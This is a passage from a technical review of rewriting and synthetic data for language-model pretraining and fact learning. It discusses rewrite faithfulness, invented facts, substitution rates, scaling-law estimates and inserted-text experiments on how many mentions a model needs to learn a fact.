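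This experiment compares versions of one small model with each other, not model-generated text with human writing, but it shows that a single diversity score can be misleading. The result also depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a generator picks unlikely tokens. The table shows the changes after nine rounds at three temperatures, in samples of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words. The last column shows the final model's perplexity on a human-written novel, relative to the original model's.

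| Temperature | Distinct words | Collision entropy | Perplexity of the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 bits | 11.6 times higher |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 bits | 3.8 times higher |
| 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 bits | 109.8 times higher |

The model with the most varied output was by far the worst at predicting human text, so text can have high entropy without being informative. If a generator put a random shut-off temperature in every rewrite of the pump manual, the rewrites would have higher entropy than accurate ones, but a model could not learn the real temperature from them. Epiplexity, which Su and colleagues used to select training text, is designed to exclude this kind of randomness.

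A fall in the number of distinct words isn't necessarily bad. When Srivastava finetuned GPT-2 on human text, its output used fewer distinct words, and used them more evenly, but its perplexity on other human text fell by 40%, meaning it predicted that text better. None of the entropies changed in a way that reliably showed whether a model had become worse at predicting human text.

### Details that rewrites leave out

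None of these statistics measures whether a rewrite is accurate. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) tested this by listing the key points of 30,000 web pages and checking whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. Its own rewrites came from a small generator trained with reinforcement learning to improve the pages while keeping their meaning, structure and approximate length. They supported about 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than rewrites from two earlier methods that rely on prompting alone.

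A rewrite's length can be a sign that it has dropped or added information. Yu and Xiong found that prompting a model without special training tended to produce short, summary-like text. When they trained the generator without a reward for keeping to the original length, it produced much longer text that could contain extraneous information. Some omissions are harmless, though, since their generator often removed advertisements and other irrelevant material.

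Lee and colleagues avoided some of these losses by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase one paragraph at a time and instructing it to keep details such as drug doses in medical reports and docket numbers in court opinions. The paraphrases were slightly longer than the originals on average (6,180 tokens compared with 5,858). They contained fewer of the exact answers to the factual test items, but nearly as many of the word pairs that make up those answers (91% compared with 92%), which suggests that GPT-4.1 mostly reworded the answers rather than dropping them.

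Two collections of rewrites made for research on detecting AI-written text suggest that rewriting mostly preserves meaning but loses some details. *PeerReveal* (2026) used a language model to compare 1,810 rewritten peer reviews with the human originals. The model rated 91.2% of them faithful, and 99.5% kept the reviewer's overall judgement. The unfaithful ones mostly dropped a detail, such as a citation. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 91,953 rewritten abstracts with their originals. The rewrites stayed close in meaning but lost some numbers and capitalised terms, and some models lost more than others.

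A generator might write that the Tarn 40 stops when its bearing gets too hot but leave out the temperature. An occasional omission does little harm if there are many rewrites. If each of 50 paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of leaving out the temperature, about 45 would still contain it. However, the same generator with the same prompt may repeatedly omit the same details. A footnote limiting the figure to pumps built after 2019 could be missing from all 50. This is another reason to keep the original in the training data.

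### Invented facts and lost hedges

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, checked 501 rewrites of French medical texts that they had made for training. They had told the generator not to invent any medical facts, values or entities. A second language model compared each rewrite with its source and found these problems:

| Problem | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | 9.0% |
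| Changed clinical relations | 3.6% |
| Altered negation | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 10.4% |

Huang and colleagues read all the rewrites that the model had flagged for invented facts and found that most did contain them. They did not check the unflagged rewrites in the same way, so the true rate of invention could be higher. When a source was short or garbled, the generator sometimes made up a fluent account of a patient's illness. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case it reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

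At a rate of 9%, four or five of every 50 rewrites of a document would contain an invented fact. A generator should invent less from a clean manual than from a garbled web page, so the rate may be lower. The harm also depends on whether the errors repeat. A model that trains on 45 correct temperatures and five different wrong ones will probably learn the correct one. But if the manual says that the pump "usually" restarts without damage and every rewrite drops "usually", the rewrites give the model no evidence of the exception.

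Huang and colleagues tested 19 generator set-ups and found that their factual accuracy varied widely, from 1.88 to 4.77 out of 5 as rated by another model. But accuracy alone did not make good training text. MedGemma-27B scored 4.67 and a Qwen model scored 4.71. Compared with a model trained on the original texts, one trained on the Qwen rewrites did much better on medical language tests, while one trained on MedGemma's did worse. The trained models were encoders, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text.

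### Similarity scores can hide missing facts

Checking every fact takes a lot of work, so researchers often use an automatic score such as BERTScore. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, taking the surrounding words into account. *ReScraper* (2026) reports an average score of 0.89 for web pages rewritten for pretraining and concludes that the rewrites preserve the content.

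A BERTScore alone is weak evidence that a rewrite preserves the content of the original. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reconstructed texts after most of the words had been deleted, and four people checked which facts had survived. When only a tenth of the text was left, the reconstructions preserved 3% of the facts but still had a BERTScore of about 0.84. Yu and Xiong's rewrites averaged only 0.75, although they preserved nearly all the key points.

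Scores from different set-ups evidently cannot be compared, and there is no general threshold above which a rewrite is safe. In the reconstruction experiment, texts with higher scores tended to keep more facts, so BERTScore can help find the worst rewrites in a batch. It is less useful for finding a single wrong number in a long page, because nearly all the other tokens still match.

### The context around a fact

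Rewriting can also remove the context in which people mention a fact. A mechanic might write, "It's 83, I think, but mine cuts out at 79 in summer." A rewrite that gives only "83 °C" loses the doubt, the season and the fact that pumps vary. Rewriting may also drop useful page metadata, such as a date that can show whether a manual is still current. Yu and Xiong also found that prompted rewriting tended to turn pages with headings and other formatting into plain text.

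A generator asked for varied contexts may keep returning to the same few. Huang and colleagues note that a generator asked to choose a genre and an audience together can settle on a small set of pairs, especially in a narrow field. They therefore had it list genres and audiences separately and combine them into several plausible pairs, from which they picked one at random. Generators also reuse the same names, which can cause problems in synthetic document finetuning.

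### Do models learn more from text written by people?

In the closest test so far, Lee and colleagues collected human-written explanations of two documents from the web. They trained models of different sizes on these auxiliary views and compared them with models trained on the originals and nine paraphrases. The advantage of the human-written views grew with model size, as it had with model-generated views. Lee and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive because it covers only two documents.

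This experiment compares human explanations with paraphrases. It doesn't compare human and generated explanations token for token, so it cannot show which teaches more. The result does make it less likely that auxiliary views help only because generated text is unusually clean. The two documents may also be unusual, because people had written enough about them to train on.

Yu and Xiong compared equal amounts of human and rewritten text, but for general pretraining. They trained models with 400 million parameters on 7.2 billion tokens of either human web text or rewrites, going through the text about four times. The table shows test scores on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

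| Training text | All 22 tests | World knowledge | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.271 |
| Rewrites by a prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.187 | 0.214 | 0.228 |
| Rewrites by Yu and Xiong's trained generator | 0.202 | 0.210 | 0.269 |

Models trained on either kind of rewrite did better on world knowledge than models trained on human text, while those trained on human text did slightly better on language understanding. Yu and Xiong suggest that the large generator added some of its own knowledge to the rewrites. They also think the language tests favour models trained on text that resembles human writing, which would explain why models trained on the less faithful rewrites did so badly on them.

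However, the rewrites and the human text came from different sets of pages. Yu and Xiong used an automatic filter to select the best human pages and the best rewrites. Nearly two thirds of the selected rewrites from their own method came from pages whose original text had not passed the filter. The scores therefore reflect the choice of pages as well as the rewriting. The tests also do not measure knowledge of facts from particular documents.

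No one seems to have trained models on equal amounts of human and generated text about the same documents and then tested them on those documents' facts. Such an experiment would also need separate questions about what the documents state and what only the human explanations add.

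## How much natural text can rewritten text replace in pretraining?

Developers also rewrite text on a much larger scale to pretrain models from scratch. They want a model that is good at many things rather than one that knows a particular manual, and they expect to run short of good natural text. The substitution rate is the number of synthetic tokens needed to replace one natural token for a stated goal. A rate below 1 means that synthetic tokens are more useful than natural ones for that goal.

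### The first claims of large savings

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web*. They used Mistral-7B to rewrite pages from C4, a large and rather noisy collection of web text, in chunks of about 300 tokens, because rewrites of longer passages tended to lose information. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts of rewrites and original pages.

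"Rephrasing the Web" reports that WRAP produces equally good models with a fifth of the data or a third of the compute. The table shows average test scores for 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens in total. RefinedWeb is another collection of web text.

| Natural text available | General understanding (8 tests) | Specialised knowledge (5 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 (85 billion tokens) | 50.2% | 42.1% |
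| All of C4 (170 billion) | 50.3% | 42.4% |
| RefinedWeb (320 billion) | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| Half of C4, with rewrites | 52.3% | 44.0% |

Doubling the natural text from C4 raised the general score by only 0.1 points, so almost any improvement in that score looks equivalent to an enormous amount of natural text. Nearly all of WRAP's two-point lead over the model trained on all of C4 came from two of the eight tests, one with yes-or-no questions and one about common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that the generator may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages, in which case the model learned from the generator as well as from C4. They conclude that synthetic data cannot impart "new knowledge" and only speeds up pretraining.

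Generating the rewrites took about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,000 to train one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. The method saves compute only if the developer trains several models on the same rewrites, or trains a much larger model.

### Mixtures work better than rewrites alone

Later work confirmed that rewrites can speed up pretraining, but only when mixed with natural text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. Mistral-7B rewrote some of these pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics from the pages, relying much more on its own knowledge than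 it did for the rewrites. The main measure was the trained models' loss on 15 collections of other text.

Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web pages alone, and the fitted trends suggest that it would do worse for larger models. Textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss. But when there was a lot of training data, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone.

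The best proportion depended on the kind of text and the scale:

- For Wikipedia-style rewrites, it was about 30% throughout.
- For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest experiments towards 30% in larger ones.
- For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale, but it generally stayed below the proportions for rewrites.

The figure of 30% is approximate, because none of the ten proportions tested in this search was between 20% and 50%. The exact proportion of rewrites mattered little. A mixture with 67% rewrites did about as well as one with 33%, slightly better with more data and slightly worse in larger models. The proportion mattered more for textbooks. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 33% textbooks overtook one trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but with 67% textbooks it did worse than the web-only model.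 The advantage of the 33% textbook mixture also seemed to shrink as models grew.

Mixtures may work better partly because each kind of text lacks some useful words. Kang and colleagues found that no collection covered all the words that were common in the test text, and that models had high losses on words that were rare or missing in their training data. Word coverage and frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since Common Crawl had the widest coverage and the word frequencies closest to the test text, yet it was not the best training data.

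The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is relative to training on unfiltered web pages. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, and Kang and colleagues compare their Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering. So a developer who has already removed the bad pages will probably benefit less.

### Which formats help most

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts, generators and sources by test scores instead of loss. The team, mainly at the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens for these comparisons and used the results to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. In the standard experiment, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens, half from rewrites and half from natural pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The model's score was its average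 over 12 tests.

Training only on the highly educational pages gave a score of 11.82. DCLM, the best natural collection they tried, gave 13.77. Replacing half of the educational pages with Wikipedia-style paraphrases gave 13.14, which is better than the source but worse than DCLM. Questions and answers reached 14.58. Four new formats also beat DCLM, and all of them did better with natural text than without it:

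| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Score differences of a few tenths may be due to chance, because repeating a run with a different random start changed scores by roughly that much. The overall pattern matches the single-document experiments, in which models learned more from auxiliary views than from paraphrases.

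Some of the gain may come from rewrites that resemble the tests. Table-format rewrites raised the score on SQuAD's questions by almost 19 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Adding natural text mainly restored the common-sense scores. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking text that matches a test's format for better training data.

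They also varied the proportion of rewrites from 10% to 90% and got the best scores between 60% and 80%, about twice the proportion that minimised loss in the Common Crawl experiments. Much of the gap is probably due to measuring scores instead of loss, though the formats and source pages also differed. Other researchers later measured both on the same models and found a similar difference.

### The same opening thousands of times

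A generator can follow its instructions too consistently. With the same four prompts, rewrites by SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, gave an average score of 16.55, compared with 14.49 for rewrites by Qwen 3 of the same size. Yet Qwen 3 followed the instructions more consistently. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites, all of Qwen 3's contained a separate problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

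Qwen 3's texts were much more alike than SmolLM2's. In a larger sample of 10,000, 7,619 began with the label "Problem:", while SmolLM2's texts had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse. It resembles the repetition in SEAL's output, except that no reward had trained Qwen 3 to repeat itself.

The evidence that template collapse caused the lower scores is only suggestive. Across the generators compared, more rigid formatting was only weakly correlated with lower scores (−0.29). SmolLM2's instruction tuning had also included rewriting, which may have helped in other ways. Still, checking how many rewrites begin with the same words is quick and would catch the problem before training.

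### Small generators are often good enough

Maini and colleagues got rewrites of similar value from generators with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and worse ones from a 13-billion-parameter generator. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than the 8-billion one and was worse for Wikipedia-style text. Niklaus and colleagues found almost no benefit from generators above one billion parameters, even when the model trained on the rewrites had 6.2 billion. However, one complicated prompt, which asked the generator to plan before writing, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator. BeyondWeb, a 2025 study by DatologyAI, which sells data curation, found that the benefit of larger generators levels off near three billion parameters.

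The exact threshold evidently depends on the prompt and model family, but nobody in this group found a very large generator worth the extra compute. Smaller generators have greatly reduced the compute needed for rewriting. FinePhrase took about 14,700 GPU-hours to produce. WRAP took more GPU-hours to produce less than a fifth as many tokens, although on older hardware.

The quality of the source matters more when there is no good natural text to mix with the rewrites. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote low-quality pages as tutorials, and training on a mix of these rewrites and other low-quality pages gave a score of only 9.63. Mixing the same rewrites with highly educational pages raised the score to 12.99. Training on the educational pages alone gave 11.82, so on these tests the rewrites of bad pages were more useful than the good natural text they replaced. Rewrites of good pages did better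 still, at 14.30.

### Rewriting compared with repeating

A developer who runs out of natural text can train on it again. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a model usually learns nearly as much from a second pass as it would from new text, but it learns less from each further pass, and eventually almost nothing. Rewrites are therefore useful only if training on them works better than repeating the original text.

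Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, compared the two without using an outside generator. Their method has three steps:

1. A search program finds pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a scientific paper and computer code that implements it.
2. A model already pretrained on this data learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
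3. The model applies this skill to the whole collection and writes a new, related document for each source it is given.

A synthetic document may take up the same idea as its source in another genre, so it is not a paraphrase. In the smallest experiment, a model with three billion parameters had 10 billion tokens of natural text and enough compute to train on 200 billion. The baseline repeated the natural text 20 times, while the new method replaced some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens. A third model, representing the ideal case, trained on 200 billion different natural tokens.

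Yang and colleagues report gains of up to 60% of the ideal model's gain over repetition. This share depends heavily on the measure, as the table shows. The shares in the table are calculated from their scores, including those from two larger experiments with a trillion training tokens each.

| Measure | 3B model, 200 billion tokens | 3B model, 1 trillion tokens | 6B model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
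| Average of six question tests | 42% | 49% | 58% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 46% | 42% | 15% |
| WebQuestions (questions from web searches) | 35% | 123% | 73% |
| Perplexity on web text | 52% | 17% | 29% |

The highest average, 58%, comes from the 6-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues say the ideal model had 20 times more unique data, but that is true only of the smallest experiment. In the larger ones, it had 482 billion unique tokens, compared with 50 billion for the other models, because no more were available. The absolute gains were also small. The 6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 58.29% with repetition to 59.61%, and the ideal model scored 60.55%. With differences this small, the percentages for single tests are unreliable. The two tests of factual recall give conflicting results on whether the method works well for facts.

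Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains with SynPro. They trained models on a tenth of the natural text that would normally suit models of that size. They used reinforcement learning to train two small generators, rewarding them for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model still needed to learn from. Whenever the model stopped improving, they updated the generators and produced more text.

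Effective tokens measure SynPro's benefit as the amount of different natural text that would give the same average score on nine tests after a single pass. SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. For models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, it also did better than an equal amount of natural text without repeats, which implies a substitution rate below 1 on these tests. But the generators started from an instruction-tuned model that had trained on far more text, so some of its knowledge may have entered the rewrites despite the reward for faithfulness. The reward for useful text also relied on a set of instruction-style tasks, which could favour text that resembles the tests.

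### Working out a substitution rate

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted one that converts rewritten and repeated text into an equivalent amount of new natural text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and used SmolLM2 to write the synthetic text as questions, maths problems, FAQs and tables. They call these texts paraphrases, but most are auxiliary views.

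Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of natural tokens, and r the amount of extra text as a multiple of D. The extra text is then worth

D · R · (1 − e^(−r/R))

new natural tokens. R sets a ceiling, because however much extra text there is, it can never be worth more than R times the original. For rewrites, the fitted value is

R = e^30.50 · (D/N)^−1.52 · N^−1.30

Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as the model gets larger and as it has more natural text per parameter.

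For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion natural tokens, or 20 per parameter, the formula gives R ≈ 0.72, so even unlimited rewriting is worth at most about 8.6 billion natural tokens. If each document is rewritten once at about its original length, r is 1. The resulting 12 billion rewritten tokens are worth 12 × 0.72 × (1 − e^(−1/0.72)), or about 6.5 billion natural tokens. The substitution rate is 12/6.5, or about 1.9.

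The table gives rates for this model and for one with 100 million parameters and 2 billion natural tokens, also 20 tokens per parameter. The repetition columns use a separate set of fitted numbers.

| Extra text, as a multiple of the original | 100M model, rewrites | 100M model, repeats | 600M model, rewrites | 600M model, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
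| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 14 | 2.7 |

Rewriting the natural text and repeating it are about equally good for the smaller model, but repeating it is much better for the larger one. Qin and colleagues find that, with 20 natural tokens per parameter, rewriting has the higher ceiling for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition does for those above about 190 million. Between these sizes, the difference is not statistically clear. With less natural text per parameter, rewriting stays competitive in larger models.

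These rates are averages over all the extra text, and each additional rewritten token replaces less natural text than the average. Differentiating the formula shows that replacing one more natural token takes e^(r/R) rewritten tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, that is about 4 tokens after one full set of rewrites and more than 250 after four sets. So a developer who measures a rate of 1.9 in a small trial cannot use that rate to plan a dataset four times as large.

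### The same kind of rewrites in a larger model

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that rewriting clearly helped a model with 22 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues expect it to be ineffective from seven billion parameters upward, and the formula, if it held for much larger models, would make rewriting almost worthless in them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues took their rewrites from FinePhrase, so they used the same generator as Qin and colleagues and nearly the same formats.

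They trained four such models on 76 billion tokens each and varied only the proportion of rewrites. The natural text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The first four rows of the table give the loss in bits per byte (lower is better). Paloma is a collection of 16 kinds of text, including encyclopaedias, social media and computer code.

| Measure | No rewrites | 32% rewrites | 50% rewrites | Only rewrites |
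|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on Paloma | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 1.052 |
| Loss on answers to general questions | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Loss on maths answers | 1.328 | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.800 |
| Loss on code answers | 1.042 | 0.587 | 0.568 | 0.529 |
| Accuracy on general questions | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 59.4% |

Roberts and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on natural text would need about five times as many tokens to match the best mixture on Paloma. That mixture was 32% rewritten text, with roughly 24 billion rewritten tokens and 52 billion natural ones. Five times the total of 76 billion is 380 billion, and subtracting the 52 billion natural tokens leaves about 330 billion that the rewritten text replaced. That is about 0.07 rewritten tokens for each natural token replaced.

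That figure is far less certain than the losses in the table, because no one trained the larger natural-only model. Another fit to nearly the same runs gives a factor of 12 instead of five, which lowers the rate to about 0.03. Both fits also predict that beyond some amount of compute, no quantity of FineWeb-Edu would match the mixture, so a substitution rate would have no meaning there.

By the formula from Qin and colleagues, the 24 billion rewritten tokens would replace only about 8 billion natural ones for the same 22-billion-parameter model, or about three rewritten tokens per natural token. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

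Much of the disagreement probably comes from the text on which the researchers measured loss. Qin and colleagues used held-out documents from the same collection as their natural training text, so the ideal training data is more text from that collection, and rewrites can only be a substitute. Their formula also caps the value of a rewritten token at that of a natural one. Paloma, by contrast, contains much text unlike FineWeb-Edu. About a third of the average improvement from 32% rewrites came from one of its 16 parts, a collection of code in many programming languages. On two parts drawn from ordinary web pages, the rewrites raised the loss very slightly.

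The rate of 0.07 comes from comparing rewrites with more educational web pages, which are a poor way to learn about code. A modest amount of natural code might have brought much of the same improvement. If so, comparing the same rewrites with natural code would give a far less impressive rate.

The mixture also matters. With only rewrites as training text, the loss on Paloma was just slightly lower than with natural text alone, which implies a rate just below 1 instead of 0.07. But for maths and code, using only rewrites gave the lowest loss of the four in the table. Qin and colleagues found that validation loss predicted test performance equally well whatever the training text, but that does not hold here, because the model trained only on natural text and the one trained only on rewrites had nearly the same loss on Paloma and very different losses on maths.

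Accuracy on general questions barely changed when 32% of the training tokens were rewrites. That measure supports only the conclusion that rewritten tokens were about as good as the natural ones they replaced.

### Compute, source quality and rare facts

A developer with plenty of natural text must also decide whether rewriting is worth the compute. Roberts and colleagues count about 6N operations to train on a token and 4M to rewrite one, where N is the number of parameters in the model being trained and M is the number in the generator. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, rewriting a token takes about 11 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model on it, but about 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. This is why the proportion of rewrites that worked best on Paloma rose from under 10% at their smallest compute budget to 32% at the largest.

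When natural text is scarce, the best proportion of rewritten text can be higher still. In other experiments, Roberts and colleagues allowed only 5 billion natural tokens and used a generator of the same size as the model, pretrained on those same tokens. The generator learned to rewrite from 1,000 examples by a stronger model, so it had little outside knowledge to pass on. For a three-billion-parameter model, the best proportion rose from 13% when compute allowed three passes through the natural text to 71% when it allowed 24. The best mixtures had a lower loss on Paloma than repeating the natural text at every model size tested, although repetition did better on general questions up to six passes.

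Rewriting helps less when the source text is better. When DCLM replaced FineWeb-Edu as the source, the estimated best proportion of rewritten text fell from about 33% to 8%, ignoring the resources needed to generate it, and the improvement in loss was about a fourteenth as large.

These rates don't apply to rare facts. Natural text that replaces a rewrite may contain facts that the rewrite's source lacks, but average loss barely changes when a model learns any one of them. If a collection includes only one page about the Tarn 40 pump, a model will probably learn more about the pump's shut-off temperature from ten rewrites of that page than from a billion new tokens that never mention the pump.

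## What can experiments with inserted texts tell us about how much data a model needs?

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a particular fact. To find out how many mentions a fact needs, researchers therefore invent many facts and insert texts about them into the training data, varying the number of texts per fact. After training, they test the model and find the number of texts at which it recalls, say, half of the facts. They then conclude that a model needs about that many natural mentions to learn a real fact of the same kind.

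Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people with educational web pages to make a billion-token training set. Each person had between 1 and 256 biographies, which varied in wording and sentence order. A model with about 42 million parameters rarely learned a fact from eight or fewer exposures. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

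The experiment shows how many biographies this model needed to pass this test. To conclude from this that a fact needs 10 to 100 mentions on the web, we must assume that a natural mention teaches the model as much as a biography does.

### What the inference assumes

An estimate is too low if a model needs more natural mentions than the experiment suggests, and too high if it needs fewer.

An estimate of data needs based on inserted texts assumes that natural mentions devote as much of their text to the fact as the inserts do. Lu and Zhang's biographies have about 63 tokens for six facts, or roughly ten per fact. A thread on a mechanics' forum may run to 2,000 tokens and give the Tarn 40's shut-off temperature once. If the rest of the thread distracts from the number, the estimate is too low, and an estimate in tokens will be much further off than one in mentions. If the thread explains the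 number, the estimate may be too high.

The inserts also have to vary about as much as natural mentions do. If they are exact copies, the estimate will often be too high, because varied mentions would have prepared the model better for reworded questions. If a generator words every insert differently, the estimate may be too low, because the web contains many copies. Nik Khah (2026) counted exact copies of sentences in the training data of two open model families in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one collection and about ten times in the other.

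Mentions in another language are an extreme case of variety. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* inserted invented facts in English and Arabic and compared how much accuracy a model gained from exposures in each. An exposure in the other language was worth only 0.9% of one in the test language for a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% for one with seven billion. If the larger model needs 100 English exposures to answer a question in English, it needs about 189 in total when half of the natural mentions are in Arabic, so an estimate that ignores language would be too low.

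Inserts are usually cleaner than natural text. They agree with each other and give the subject's full name, whereas some mechanics will write 79 °C instead of 83 °C, or "the Tarn" when they mean another pump. Because inserts lack this noise, experiments with them underestimate how much natural text a model needs. Generator errors inflate the estimate, because the model needs extra inserts to outweigh the wrong ones.

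Timing can bias the estimate in either direction. A model tested right after its last insert has had no time to forget, so the estimate is too low for facts whose mentions are spread across a long training run. If the inserts come only near the start of training, the estimate may be too high, because a more fully trained model might learn more from each one. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 training steps. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times but forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times, so frequency alone evidently does not determine what a model knows. It learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps.

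Estimates of how much data a model needs also depend on the training settings. Each insert has more influence on the weights in a small batch, which makes the estimate too low for a full pretraining run, unless repeated copies cause overfitting, which raises the estimate. Developers can also save computation by doing the main calculations with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Lu and Zhang found that models trained this way needed 1.32 times as many exposures when the training data was all biographies, and 1.52 times as many when it was mostly web text. An experiment in 16 bits would therefore give too low an estimate for a model trained in 4 bits.

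Experimenters mostly train small models, because a full set of runs with a large one would cost too much. Larger models tend to learn rare facts from fewer mentions, so an estimate based on small models is probably too high for them.

The test also has to match the goal. Choosing one of four options is easier than producing the answer, and producing the answer is easier than using it. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model that can state a fact may still fail to use it, so a multiple-choice test gives too low an estimate of the data needed for a model to use a fact. Badly written options can also make the estimate too low by giving the answer away. In one set of questions from *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, about invented people with common names, a model scored about 60% with no exposures, although guessing at random would give 25%. An unfamiliar form of request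 makes the estimate too high, because the model may fail to retrieve a fact it has learned.

Several of these biases usually make the estimate too low, while using small models makes it too high. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

### Counting mentions in natural text

Researchers can avoid inserts by counting how often facts appear in a model's real training data and comparing the counts with what the model recalls. Early work on rare knowledge, notably by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues in 2023, estimated exposures from how often the training data mentioned the entities involved. It found that models learn much more slowly than they do in experiments with inserts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that the difference may come from overcounting exposures, since a text can mention an entity without stating the fact.

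Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a mention whenever the subject and object of a fact appeared in the same sentence, allowing for alternative names. A sentence containing "Boeing 747" and "Boeing" thus counts as a mention of who makes the aircraft, whatever else it is about. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions and fitted this curve to the answers:

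F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of counted mentions, F(x) is the probability of a correct answer, and α measures how quickly each model learns. The table shows the formula's results for the models with the lowest α (0.084) and the highest (0.120).

| Counted mentions | GPT-2 design, 209M parameters | Llama design, 360M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
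| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

By this formula, the Llama model needs about 110 counted mentions to reach 50%, while the GPT-2 model needs about 840. So the estimate can vary nearly eightfold even among small models trained on the same data.

However, the formula fits frequent facts badly. The same Llama model correctly answered 85.4% of questions about facts with at least 1,024 counted mentions, but the formula predicts that accuracy only at about three million mentions. This makes the formula unreliable for estimating how many mentions give high accuracy.

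The 360-million-parameter Llama model did better than the 208-million one on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions (32.7% compared with 29.1%), but slightly worse on more frequent facts (85.4% compared with 88.7%). Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the advantage on rare facts keeps growing in models above a billion parameters.

Their counts can be too low or too high. They miss facts split between two sentences, which makes models seem to need fewer mentions than they do, and they include sentences that name both entities without stating the fact, which makes models seem to need more.

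Counts from one collection are also a poor guide to counts in another. For 747 sentences from six novels, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of 0.15 between the number of copies in the two collections. Counts of exact matches are minimums, because the search misses copies that differ by even a quotation mark or line break. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically finds nothing, even when the collection contains many copies of the book.

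Sentences that appear very often also tend to be famous, which makes the effects of frequency and fame hard to separate. In Nik Khah's study, the sentences with more than about a thousand copies were famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels. The study measured how easily models predict sentences, not whether they recall facts, but the same problem affects factual recall. A huge number of sentences mention that Paris is the capital of France, but people also write about Paris in many other ways, so a correlation between mentions and recall cannot show how much of the learning came from the mentions.

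### Adding and removing natural documents

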